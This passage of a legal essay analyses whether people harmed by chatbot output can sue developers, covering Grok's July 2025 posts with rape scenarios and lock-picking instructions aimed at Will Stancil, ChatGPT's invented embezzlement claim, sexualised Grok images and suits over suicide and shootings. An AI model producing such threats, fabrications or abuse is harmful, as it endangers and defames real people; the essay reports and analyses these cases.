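On 8 July 2025, the day of the "MechaHitler" posts, Grok also began describing the rape and murder of Will Stancil, a Minneapolis lawyer and political commentator. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota political analyst Will Stancil faces disturbing threats from X chatbot Grok* (2025) reports that, by Stancil's count, hundreds of X users were asking it to. Grok gave instructions for picking the lock on his front door. TheWrap's *X User Threatens to Sue Elon Musk After Grok AI Devises Plan* quotes one post that listed lockpicks, gloves, a flashlight and lube for "a midnight visit to Will's". Less than a month earlier, a gunman had killed the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband in their home.

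The posts attacked Stancil personally rather than for a trait such as race, so they are at the edge of what counts as hateful output. They are still a good test, because the facts favour the claimant about as much as they ever will. The chatbot's official account named him publicly, and he took screenshots before the company deleted the worst posts. He could also point to a sudden change, since he said Grok had refused similar requests two days earlier.

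Even so, each of his claims has problems. Defamation is a poor fit, because a hypothetical plan for a burglary contains no statement about Stancil that could be false. The posts were frightening, but they were instructions for other people to attack him, not a threat by xAI to do so. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a criminal case, the Supreme Court held that the state cannot punish a threat unless the speaker at least recklessly disregarded how threatening it would seem. That standard fits a user who asked for a break-in plan better than a company whose software supplied one.

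Intentional infliction of emotional distress looks more promising, since Stancil could argue that xAI was reckless. He told MPR News in *Social media AI bot targets Minneapolis attorney and liberal political commentator* (2025) that if you take the seat belts off a roller coaster, "it's completely predictable that someone's gonna get tossed out eventually". xAI could cite *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), in which the Supreme Court barred public figures from recovering for distress over a publication unless it contained a false statement of fact made with knowledge or reckless disregard of its falsity. It could argue that Stancil was a public figure because he had run for the state legislature and had 100,000 followers on X. His lawyers could reply that *Falwell* was about a crude parody, and that instructions for breaking into a man's home are not parody.

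Stancil would also have difficulty showing that the harm was severe. He told The Minnesota Star Tribune, "Who cares, [Grok is] a robot," and said that the people asking the questions had unnerved him more. That seems a sensible reaction, but xAI's lawyers would quote it to argue that he wasn't badly harmed. A negligence claim would have to satisfy the Minnesota rule from *K.A.C. v. Benson*, and nobody reported that an attacker had come to his door or that he had become ill. If someone had used Grok's instructions to hurt him, he would have had a much better case because he could have shown a bodily injury.

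Stancil appears not to have sued. The day after the posts, he said he was "considering" a suit, and he told MPR News that he was in the early stages of legal action. A later profile in UnHerd says he had threatened to sue. His reasons are not public, so the apparent lack of a suit does not prove that he had no claim.

Stancil could in theory sue the users instead. In Spitfire News' *Is Grok liable for sexual harassment?*, the law professor Mary Anne Franks said that a woman whose selfie a user had asked Grok to sexualise might sue that user for intentional infliction of emotional distress, but would have to identify the user first. Stancil would have to identify the users behind hundreds of accounts, many of which are probably anonymous.

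Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, did sue xAI, but over a different kind of injury. Her suit, filed in New York in January 2026, alleges that Grok altered real photographs of her, some from her childhood, to make sexual images. She said she had asked xAI to remove the images and it had failed to, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). Many American legislatures have passed laws about sexual images that people make or share without consent, but no comparable set of laws covers violent prose about a named man.

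Butler, in *Grok, Garcia, and Liability for Rogue AI*, argues that victims should use product liability because better safeguards at the company would stop the harm at its source, while suits against individual users would not. This is a good argument about prevention, but the case it relies on, *Garcia v. Character.AI*, concerned a boy's death. Butler hopes the threat of a product suit will make companies act before someone gets hurt, but a company has little to fear from such a suit when its chatbot has produced terrifying words but no physical injury.

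### Suing over the output as the company's own statement

Defamation avoids that problem because damage to reputation is itself an injury. The claimant generally has to show that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement of fact about her to someone else and was at fault, but not that the chatbot had a defect. A private person usually has to prove negligence, while a public figure has to prove "actual malice", a misleading name for knowing that a statement was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was.

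Courts in Georgia, Delaware, Hamburg and Munich have ruled on claims of this kind. None of the four rulings awarded money.

| Case | Stage | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Walters v. OpenAI*, Georgia, 19 May 2025 | Summary judgment, which a court gives without a trial after the sides have gathered evidence | OpenAI won |
| *Campact v. xAI*, Hamburg, 23 September 2025 | Interim injunction, with no oral hearing | The court barred xAI from repeating the statement |
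| *Publishing House 24 and GeraMont v. Google*, Munich, 28 May 2026 | Interim injunction | The court barred Google from repeating nearly all the disputed statements |
| *Starbuck v. Google*, Delaware, 24 July 2026 | Motion to dismiss, before any evidence | The case continues |

*Walters* appears to have been the first suit to allege that a chatbot had defamed someone, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). A journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun rights foundation. ChatGPT wrongly replied that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, doubted the reply and established within 90 minutes that ChatGPT had made it up.

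Judge Tracie Cason ruled that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the reply as fact. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before, and OpenAI had repeatedly warned him that it might. The judge also found no fault on OpenAI's part. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a program it knew would make errors, but she answered that this standard would amount to strict liability. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, and he had not rebutted OpenAI's expert. He had also conceded that he suffered no actual damages.

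That case was too weak to be a good guide to stronger ones, as the law professor Eric Goldman points out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on his blog. He adds that this kind of litigation has little future if a general disclaimer is enough to defeat liability, and that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which a court would judge it. The finding about the reader is also narrow, because it concerned one sceptical journalist in a private chat. People who see the shop's chatbot abuse a woman on a public page may know nothing about chatbots and may never have seen a disclaimer.

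Robert Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, has more facts to support his claim. He is suing Google for $15 million over 22 outputs from August to October 2025. They include false statements that he had sexually assaulted women, had a criminal record and had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Google does not contend that any of them is true.

The allegation closest to hateful output is background, not one of the 22 outputs. In December 2023 Starbuck found that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was linking him to a "notorious white supremacist", whom PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* names as Richard Spencer. Bard would also argue for Starbuck's execution when asked. He complained publicly on X that month and again in February 2024. A Google employee corresponded with him, then wrote that she had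 tried and failed to help and had resigned. His lawsuit also relies on written notices that he sent on 31 July and 12 August 2025, which Google's legal department received. The first of the 22 outputs is from 14 August. Google's spokesman said that most of the issues were Bard errors that the company had addressed in 2023, which is hard to reconcile with those dates.

Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, refused to dismiss the case. Under Delaware's rules, a claim survives this stage if it could conceivably succeed, even if it probably won't. The notices might have identified the same falsehoods, and the responsible people at Google might have read them and done nothing. The Bard episode could count too, because Google had merged Bard into Gemini and the two might share a fault. For injury, the judge accepted Starbuck's stated fear that someone would attack him or his family,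 because Tennessee, where he lives, allows damages for distress in defamation cases. So distress that would probably be too little for a negligence claim can be enough when a chatbot has made a false statement of fact.

Part of the case rests on statements that Google's AI generated about itself. According to Starbuck, these included that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whom Google's executives disliked. Google objected that Starbuck could hardly call the program a habitual liar and then rely on its word. Adams would not rule out, without evidence, that the program "can review and understand its own programming and design". That is very doubtful as an account of how language models work, for the same reasons that Grok's explanations of its own posts were. Delaware's pleading rules are unusually permissive, as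 the law professor Eugene Volokh discusses in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), and the same allegation could well fare worse in a stricter court or after expert testimony.

Judge Adams left the new legal questions open (Claims Journal, 2026). Google had accepted, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory, so nobody argued the point. A public figure must eventually prove that particular people at the company acted with actual malice, and it is unclear who those people are when no employee wrote or read the words. Adams also declined to decide how much weight to give Google's disclaimers, since they were not yet in evidence. None of Google's three arguments relied on Section 230, the US statute that protects online services from liability as the publisher of content supplied by others.

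The German courts had much less trouble attributing the words to the company. In the Hamburg case, Grok posted a reply in German on 6 August 2025 listing organisations that supposedly depended on state money. The reply included the claim that Campact, a campaigning association, got a high share of its funds from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any. In the order reported as LG Hamburg (2025), the Hamburg Regional Court held that the AI origin of the post made no difference, because xAI ran the account and had at least adopted the statements as its own by presenting them there. The court reasoned that users would give the posts particular weight, even though a machine had written them, because Grok described its own statements as based on facts. If xAI repeats the statement, it risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

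Because the claim harmed Campact's reputation, xAI had to produce some evidence for it. It offered none, as Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* also notes, so the court treated the claim as untrue for the purposes of the case. The ruling is therefore less of a finding about the truth than it may seem, and xAI might do better with evidence and a full hearing.

Google did defend itself in Munich, where its AI Overviews had confused two publishers with unrelated companies, describing them as "known for dubious business practices" and connecting them with subscription traps. (Digital Policy Alert's *Germany* names the publishers as Publishing House 24 and GeraMont.) Google argued that it was only displaying what other websites said, and so was liable only if it ignored a report of an obvious violation. German courts had accepted that argument for ordinary search links. According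 to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, the Munich court rejected it here because the overview was in Google's own words and made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google could have compared the summary with its sources. The links did not excuse Google either, because the overview made sense by itself and gave readers no reason to check them. The ruling is provisional, and TCI Law did not know whether Google had appealed.

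Much of the difference between the German and American results comes from what the claimants asked for. German law generally requires claimants to prove fault if they want damages, but not if they only want a court to stop a false statement. Campact and the publishers could therefore win without showing what anyone at xAI or Google knew. In Delaware, the defendant's knowledge may decide the case, which is why Starbuck's notices matter so much. An injunction is easier to win, but it doesn't compensate anyone for what people have already read.

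Each of these disputes was about something that a court could check, such as a criminal record or a source of funding. If the shop's chatbot called the woman vermin and told her to leave the country, there would be nothing to prove false. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that a statement must be provable as false to count as defamation, at least where a news organisation writes about a matter of public concern. If the chatbot falsely added that she had a conviction for funding terrorists, she could sue over that sentence, though the rest may have hurt her more. Holocaust denial is plainly false, but a defamation claim over it fails in the United States because it is not a statement about any particular claimant.

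She might do better in Germany, where a named person can seek an injunction against a gross insult as well as a false statement, and courts can award money for the most serious attacks. If xAI adopts Grok's posts as its own words, that should presumably apply to insults as well as factual claims. But neither the Hamburg case nor the Munich case involved an insult, so her lawyer would still have to persuade a court of this.

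## Deciding whether product liability applies at all

A product liability claim may suit a woman whom the shop's chatbot called vermin, because it does not require a false statement. But judges developed product liability for things like trucks and bottles, and an American developer can argue that a chatbot is not a product, that the First Amendment protects what it writes, or that Section 230 bars the claim. If any of these arguments succeeds, it can end the case before the woman's lawyers see the chatbot's logs.

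### Books, charts and chatbots

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a book's paper and binding are a product but the ideas and expression inside are not. Two people had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which of the wild mushrooms they had picked were safe to eat, and both became so ill that they needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher and lost. The judges feared that strict liability would discourage people from sharing ideas and theories.

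The mushroom pickers had cited several cases that Jeppesen, a publisher of aeronautical charts, lost after plane crashes. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), a chart showed the approach to Las Vegas from above and from the side, in two drawings that seemed to share a scale but did not. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), Jeppesen was liable for a chart of a faulty government landing procedure, even though it had copied the procedure accurately. The *Winter* court distinguished these cases by comparing a chart to a compass, because a pilot uses both as instruments. It considered the mushroom book more like a book about how to use a compass. The court added that software might be treated like the compass if it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

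A chatbot could fall on either side of this line, depending on what someone uses it for. If a person photographs a mushroom and asks whether it is edible, a wrong answer is much like a wrong chart. The abuse that the shop's chatbot posted is closer to the book, because it hurts through what it expresses and nobody relies on it for guidance. The remark about software in *Winter* helps the woman most, since a shop wants a chatbot that answers customers, and one that insults a stranger for her religion has failed to do that. The developer would reply that the shop asked for an edgy chatbot and received one.

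In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become attached to a chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of a federal court in Florida, allowed most of the mother's claims to proceed. Conway treated the Character A.I. app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks and reporting tools, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app".

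Goldman calls this line illusory in the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He also argues that an app's design is part of the developer's expression. The line works reasonably well when the complaint is that a child could use the app at all, since an age check would have kept a 14-year-old out regardless of what the chatbot wrote. In the shop example, though, the injury comes entirely from the words. The woman would have nothing to sue about if the chatbot had posted a polite answer, even with the same edgy instruction and the same missing filter.

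Her lawyer could correctly answer that an output filter is as much a part of the app as an age check. But a filter for hateful output depends on what the words mean. To decide whether the developer should have installed a better one, a jury would have to judge expression, by reading the post and deciding whether a reasonable company would have blocked it. Judge Conway's distinction is easier to apply to controls that ignore meaning, such as a setting that lets anyone stop a chatbot from posting about them. It may also hold for a manufacturing defect, such as an update that switches off a filter, because the court wouldn't have to make its own rule about which ideas are dangerous.

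Conway also let the mother pursue Google as a component maker. According to the complaint, Google originally built the underlying language model and helped integrate it into the app. Goldman worries that this reasoning would expose anyone who supplies a model to strict liability for whatever other companies build with it. The woman's lawyer would welcome the reasoning because it offers a way to sue the developer even though the shop ran the chatbot.

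Two dissenting judges in New York's Appellate Division, Fourth Department, took a broader view of what a product is in *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a case about social media and a racist mass shooting. The Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, but it includes other things if people distribute and use them in a similar enough way. The dissenters thought social media platforms qualified because the companies alone control the design, every user gets the same platform, and the companies are best placed to know about its dangers. They did not think it mattered that users provide data instead of paying money.

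Most of this applies to chatbots, but the point about uniformity applies less well. A developer may supply the same model to every customer, but each reply is new and depends on the deployer's instructions and what the user typed. The developer could therefore argue that it provides a service, which product liability does not normally cover. Goldman would go further and limit the doctrine to physical goods.

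Even if the chatbot is a product, the shop probably did not sell it. Strict liability applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute a product, and the shop only used the chatbot to talk to customers. The woman would therefore bring her product claim mainly against the developer and sue the shop for negligence, which doesn't require a product. Negligence claims can succeed against technology companies. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 a California jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed addictive features that harmed young users. But a negligence claim over a chatbot's words must still overcome the First Amendment and Section 230.

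### The argument that output is protected speech

If the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, a court cannot award damages just because the output is hateful. Developers can make a good case for protection. They choose the training data, rate the model's answers and write its instructions, and these choices resemble an editor's. For example, xAI's instruction that Grok should not shy away from "politically incorrect" claims was an editorial policy. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court wrote that selecting and arranging other people's posts is "expressive activity of its own". Shaping what a chatbot will say seems at least as expressive.

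Readers have rights as well. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the recipients' rights and did not decide whether the foreign senders had any. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's users could have a right to read its answers even if nobody counts as the speaker. Another reason to give output some protection is that a state could otherwise forbid chatbots to criticise its governor.

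The argument against protection is that nobody means the words. No employee of the developer wrote the abuse about the woman, read it before it appeared or necessarily agrees with it. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt about content moderation, asking whether any human being has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners let a language model decide which posts are hateful and remove them. The majority also did not decide whether feeds that respond only to what users do are protected. A chatbot that copies the tone of a thread, as xAI said Grok had done in July 2025, resembles such a feed.

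xAI would have particular difficulty claiming the July posts as its own expression, since it apologised for them and blamed old code. That isn't a complete answer, because newspapers have constitutional protection for many honest mistakes. But a newspaper at least chose to print the article that contained the mistake, whereas nobody at xAI chose these posts.

In *Garcia* the defendants relied on their users' rights as listeners. Conway agreed that they could assert those rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", because they had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". Goldman finds this plainly wrong, since stringing words together is what speech is, and thinks the real question is who the speaker was. He thinks the defendants avoided that question because a company that claims the words as its own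 to win a First Amendment argument may regret it in a defamation suit. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle the case in January 2026, before Conway had returned to the issue.

Goldman seems right that the output is speech in the ordinary sense, and readers do not lose their rights because no speaker means it. But protection would not defeat every claim. The dissenters in the Fourth Department pointed out that if it did, nobody could sue a manufacturer over a missing warning, or a doctor for failing to explain the risks of an operation, because both cases are about words. The context of the abuse also matters. The church in *Snyder v. Phelps* won largely because its signs addressed public issues. It is much harder to argue that a shop chatbot's insults to a private woman on a sales page are part of a public debate, though insults about religion can become part of one.

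### Section 230 and text that a model composes

Under Section 230, enacted in 1996, no provider or user of an online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider". The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so one piece of text can have several. The law protects X when a user posts racial abuse there, but if Grok composes the abuse, xAI's software has produced the words, and it is hard to see who "another" provider would be.

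Not everything a chatbot posts is new, however. The incidents from the investigation of Grok, Tay and Google's overviews differ a good deal in how much the company's software added:

| What the chatbot posts | Example | Argument for Section 230 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A user's words, copied exactly | The text from X profiles that Grok repeated in August 2026 | Fairly strong, because the user wrote all of it |
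| A summary that adds a claim none of its sources makes | The Google overview in the Munich case | Weak for the added claim |
| New abuse after users bait the chatbot | Many of Grok's posts of 8 July 2025 | Weak, though the company can say that the users drew it out |
| New abuse that nobody asked for | The unprompted post that Angus Johnston described | Very weak |

Developers have two main arguments for extending the protection to new text. The first is that a model merely remixes other people's writing. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that this defense should fail when the claimant can prove that the falsehood did not exist before the chatbot published it, and cites Eugene Volokh's observation that people also speak by rearranging words they have come across. The second is that a chatbot is a neutral tool, which works the same way whether a user wants a recipe or a slur.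 Three lawyers, Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, think this logic should protect even generative AI tools, and note that courts have applied it to software that suggests keywords or picks an audience for an advertisement.

Courts have applied Section 230 generously in the past. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that they "have and will continue to" extend its protection as far as possible, and that this was why Senator Josh Hawley had proposed a bill to exclude AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch was more sceptical at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, saying that AI which generates poetry or polemics goes beyond choosing or digesting content and would not be protected. His remark has no legal force, but it fits the words of the statute better than the neutral-tool argument does.

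Cases about older software show where judges have looked for a boundary. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued after a car carrying their sons crashed at more than 100 miles an hour. They claimed that a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed encouraged reckless driving. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not apply, because Snap had built the filter itself and the claim did not depend on what any user had written. It also said that the parents could not have sued over other people's videos of dangerous driving.

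*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) went much further. TikTok's software had recommended a user's video of the "Blackout Challenge" to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting it. The federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not cover it. The court took that idea from *Moody*, which had treated such expression as a reason to protect platforms. If recommending someone else's video counts as a company's own speech, composing a new sentence surely does too. But *Anderson* is an outlier, and a claim against a chatbot developer does not need to rely on it.

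*Bouck v. Meta* is more directly relevant because AI had allegedly written some of the disputed words. Scammers used Facebook and Instagram advertisements to lure people into buying Chinese penny stocks, and the investors alleged that Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool had generated text and images for the advertisements. In March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in San Francisco refused to apply Section 230. He gave the example of a scammer who asks for an advertisement promising astronomical weekly returns and gets back "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" Baran and colleagues quote him as writing that the scammers did not come up with this language and that "it was all Meta".

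Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have written the line "without the inspiration from the scammers", according to the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026). This helps the woman because the developer will say that users baited the shop's chatbot, and on Seeborg's reasoning the model still wrote the words, even if users inspired them. On the same day he dismissed a similar suit, *Suddeth v. Meta*, because Section 230 covered the investors' only complaint, that Meta's software had spread the scammers' advertisements to more people. Section 230 can also cover AI that does not write what appears. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* describes *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which the court held that a website does not lose its protection by using generative AI to moderate posts.

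The investors in *Bouck* still lost in June. They had avoided Section 230 by arguing that Meta itself made the false statements, but Seeborg ruled that this made it a securities fraud case, which a federal statute barred them from bringing under state law. The woman's case doesn't involve securities, but she faces a similar problem, because establishing that the abuse is the developer's own makes it easier for the developer to call it protected speech.

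### Racist recommendations as a design defect

The plaintiffs in *Patterson v. Meta* faced this problem when they alleged that racist material had led to murder. On 14 May 2022 a white teenager drove more than 200 miles to a supermarket in a mostly Black neighbourhood of Buffalo, New York, killed ten people and wounded three. He believed in the "Great Replacement", a conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations with immigrants and people of colour. Survivors and relatives of victims sued the companies behind Facebook, YouTube, Reddit, 4chan and other services he had used.

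The families conceded that the First Amendment protected the racist posts and that Section 230 prevented them from suing over the posts themselves. They sued the companies as designers of defective products. According to the complaints, the software that chose what the gunman saw had fed him a steady stream of racist and violent material, while features such as badges and streaks kept him hooked. A trial judge let the case go ahead in March 2024, but an appeals court, the Fourth Department, reversed that decision 3–2 in July 2025.

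Justice Lindley, writing for the majority, was willing to assume that the platforms were products, but he found that Section 230 still protected them. Section 230 depends on the substance of a claim rather than its label, and the families' claim was about content that other people had posted. "There is no strict products liability exception to section 230," he wrote. He compared the recommendation software to an editor who chooses front-page articles, and relied on a federal ruling that had dismissed a very similar suit over the 2015 murders at a Black church in Charleston. He declined to follow *Anderson* because its reasoning would make platforms liable for every defamatory post their software recommended.

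The majority also rejected the claim that the addictive design was at fault regardless of content. It reasoned that the families could not plausibly say the killer would have murdered Black people if he had become addicted to cooking tutorials or cat videos. This reasoning resembles a replay test in which only the content changes.

In dissent, Justice Nowak replied that many of the alleged defects had nothing to do with content. The companies could have checked ages, stopped sending notifications through the night, limited time on the platform or made accounts easier to delete, all without reviewing any posts. He also thought that the companies helped to create material by pushing it at particular people, so Section 230 would not apply even if the case were about content. His alternative designs are persuasive about addiction but less so about racism, because a user with a two-hour daily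 limit can still read about the Great Replacement during that time.

Lindley also held that the First Amendment protected the recommendations. If the posts belonged to other people, Section 230 applied, and if the recommendations were the companies' own expression, the Constitution did. He called this a "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" proposition. A social network can consistently make both arguments by saying that strangers wrote the posts and that it arranged them. A chatbot developer has more difficulty, because it must say that the abuse came from someone else to use Section 230, but that the abuse reflects its own choices to claim an editor's rights. Relying on the rights of listeners, as the defendants did in *Garcia*, avoids this contradiction but does not satisfy Section 230.

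New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, upheld the dismissal by four votes to three on 23 November 2026, but largely for another reason. In an unsigned, six-paragraph opinion, the majority held that for Meta, Google and Reddit, the gunman's actions were "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain" (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*). For Discord, Twitch, Amazon and 4chan, it upheld the Section 230 ruling because the complaints had never specified what was addictive about those services. The New York Court of Appeals' *Case Issue Statements* (2026) had listed whether social media platforms are products as a question in the case, but the court did not need to answer it to rule on these grounds.

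The separate opinions favor claimants more than the result does. Judge Caitlin Halligan, who gave the majority its fourth vote, agreed with the three dissenters that the families had properly alleged "tortiously designed addictive products", so four of the seven judges accepted that part of the theory. Halligan joined the majority because the platforms had allegedly harmed the gunman, who then spent a long time planning before he harmed anyone else. She also thought the families could not separate the supposed defect from the racist content. Judge Jenny Rivera, who dissented, would have let a jury decide. One of the families' lawyers told Roy (2026, *Social media companies not liable for 2022 Buffalo mass shooter*) that foreseeability is "usually reserved for the jury".

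A footnote limits the majority's conclusion to cases in which the design harmed the attacker and did not directly harm the claimant. The conclusion would therefore not apply to the woman in the shop example, because the chatbot's post harmed her reputation and feelings without anyone else having to act. The ruling is a greater obstacle for anyone injured by a person whom a chatbot encouraged. A developer will say that if months of racist recommendations are too remote from a shooting, a few hateful replies are even more remote. The claimant's best answer is that a chatbot, unlike a stream of recommended posts, can respond to one person's stated plans.

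### The chatbot cases still in progress

A Florida suit may show whether that answer works. The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman intended and had no duty to warn. She has replied that the First Amendment does not shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

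Most of the other pending product claims against OpenAI concern harm to users and their families. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve of them, which allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In April Judge Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a federal suit over a man who killed his mother and himself. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), he reasoned that the overlapping state proceedings would not resolve every claim, so the ruling does little to settle whether ChatGPT is a product.

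Section 230 has played a smaller part in these cases than one might expect. Quinn Emanuel's *Generative AI and Section 230* (2026) finds that many early disputes over conversational AI center on theories that do not depend on it. Defendants also have a tactical reason not to raise it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that a company that can win on other grounds, as OpenAI did against Mark Walters, has no reason to risk a ruling that could deprive it of both Section 230 and First Amendment protection.

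The defence is also becoming less valuable in some courts. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reports that in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit refused to hear an early appeal by Meta, because it held that Section 230 protects a company from liability but not from being sued. On Techdirt's *section 230* page, Mike Masnick objects that the whole point of the law was to get weak cases thrown out as early as possible. If the developer loses its motion to dismiss and cannot appeal at once, it may have to hand over the prompts and filter logs that the woman needs. Massachusetts's highest court also sharply limited Section 230 in April, in a case about Instagram's effects on children, though Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* notes that many courts disagree with it.

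Lawsuits over Grok may produce a ruling on whether a chatbot's output counts as someone else's content. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in a California federal court in March 2026, alleging that Grok had turned photographs of them into sexual images. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors* (Miller, 2026) describes the suit as a possible test of Section 230. Another group is suing in San José over similar images, and xAI wants to move that case to Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. In both cases, users asked for the images and Grok made them, so a ruling on who provided the content would naturally apply to abuse that users had baited a chatbot into writing.

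## Testing for a manufacturing defect

If the woman's claim survives those arguments, her lawyer has to prove that the shop's chatbot was defective. A manufacturing defect is the most attractive kind to allege, because the developer cannot defend itself by showing it was careful. To prove one, the lawyer must show what the chatbot's intended design was, that the live chatbot departed from it, and that the departure caused the abuse.

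Suppose the developer's design sends every reply through an output filter, but an update accidentally switched the filter off the day before the abuse. The specification establishes the design, and the filter's log establishes that the chatbot departed from it. To test causation, an investigator runs a replay test and gets 80 hateful replies in 1,000 with the filter off and 4 in 1,000 with it on. The filter would have stopped about 95% of the hateful replies, so it would probably have stopped the one about her, and that degree of likelihood is generally enough to prove causation in a civil case.

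### What counts as the intended design

A bottle has a technical drawing. A chatbot has several things that could serve the same purpose, and they can conflict.

| Possible design | What would depart from it | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written policy, such as "no hateful content" | Any hateful reply | It states a goal without specifying how to build anything |
| Approved system prompt | A live prompt with different text | The approved text may itself invite abuse |
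| Version that the developer tested | Any later change | Routine improvements would be departures too |
| Trained model as it stands | Almost nothing, except a corrupted copy | Whatever the developer happened to train becomes the design |

The choice depends partly on the state. In *Casey v. Toyota* (2014), a case about an airbag, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, applied the Texas rule that a product must deviate from "the specifications or planned output". The court would not let the claimant prove a manufacturing defect by showing that the airbag had missed a performance standard. A policy against hateful content therefore probably couldn't serve as the standard in Texas, even though a chatbot's "planned output" might seem to include polite replies. It could in New Jersey, where the courts' model jury instructions tell jurors to compare the product with the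 maker's "design specifications or performance standards". But New Jersey's statute covers only property damage and certain personal injuries, which is a drawback for the woman.

California's rule is broader still. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1202. Strict Liability* (2025), a product has a manufacturing defect if it differs from the maker's design or specifications, or from "other typical units of the same product line". The state's Supreme Court has also described the test as comparing the product with the manufacturer's "intended result".

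These differences could matter for Grok. In July 2026 a federal judge in New York refused to delay transferring a suit over Grok's sexual images to Texas, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026). Moving a case to another court does not always change which law applies, but xAI would have good reason to prefer the Texas definition.

The approved system prompt and the tested version are the most workable choices. Both are definite and dated, and an engineer can compare them with what went live. Using the written policy would turn every failure of a safeguard into a manufacturing defect, a result Geistfeld calls a "perfection tax". Using the trained model as it stands would make the claim almost impossible to prove.

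An approved prompt can also weaken a manufacturing-defect claim by suggesting that the chatbot worked as intended. In January 2026 a South Carolina woman sued xAI after Grok turned a photograph of her into an image of her in a revealing bikini. Her *Class Action Complaint* (2026) alleges a design defect and, in the alternative, a manufacturing defect. The manufacturing claim alleges only that Grok is defective because it makes and posts such images, without identifying an intended design. Elsewhere in the complaint, her lawyers quote xAI's published system prompt, under which Grok has "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" unless other instructions impose them, and conclude that xAI "expressly programmed" Grok to make what users request.

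American plaintiffs may plead inconsistent theories, so this is not a mistake. But if that prompt is the design, the image conformed to it. Someone suing over hateful output from the same version would face the same problem because of the words "offensive content", and would need to find a stricter instruction elsewhere.

### xAI's two explanations

xAI blamed the "white genocide" replies of May 2025 on an unauthorised change to the prompt, and the "MechaHitler" posts that July on old code that an update had brought back. Assume for now that both explanations are true.

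A claimant could use xAI's May explanation to show that the live prompt differed from the approved one. According to Gizmodo, xAI wrote that the change had "violated xAI's internal policies and core values". The Decoder reported that xAI then restored the previous prompt, which suggests that it considered that version the proper one.

In July, xAI went further and wrote, in a statement quoted by Engadget, that the update had caused Grok "to deviate from its intended behavior" by adding "deprecated instructions" (ones it had retired). That wording is close to the Restatement's "departs from its intended design". After running its own experiments, xAI also named three of the old lines as the cause, so its apology gives a claimant some evidence for all three parts of her case. Courts generally let claimants use a company's own statements against it.

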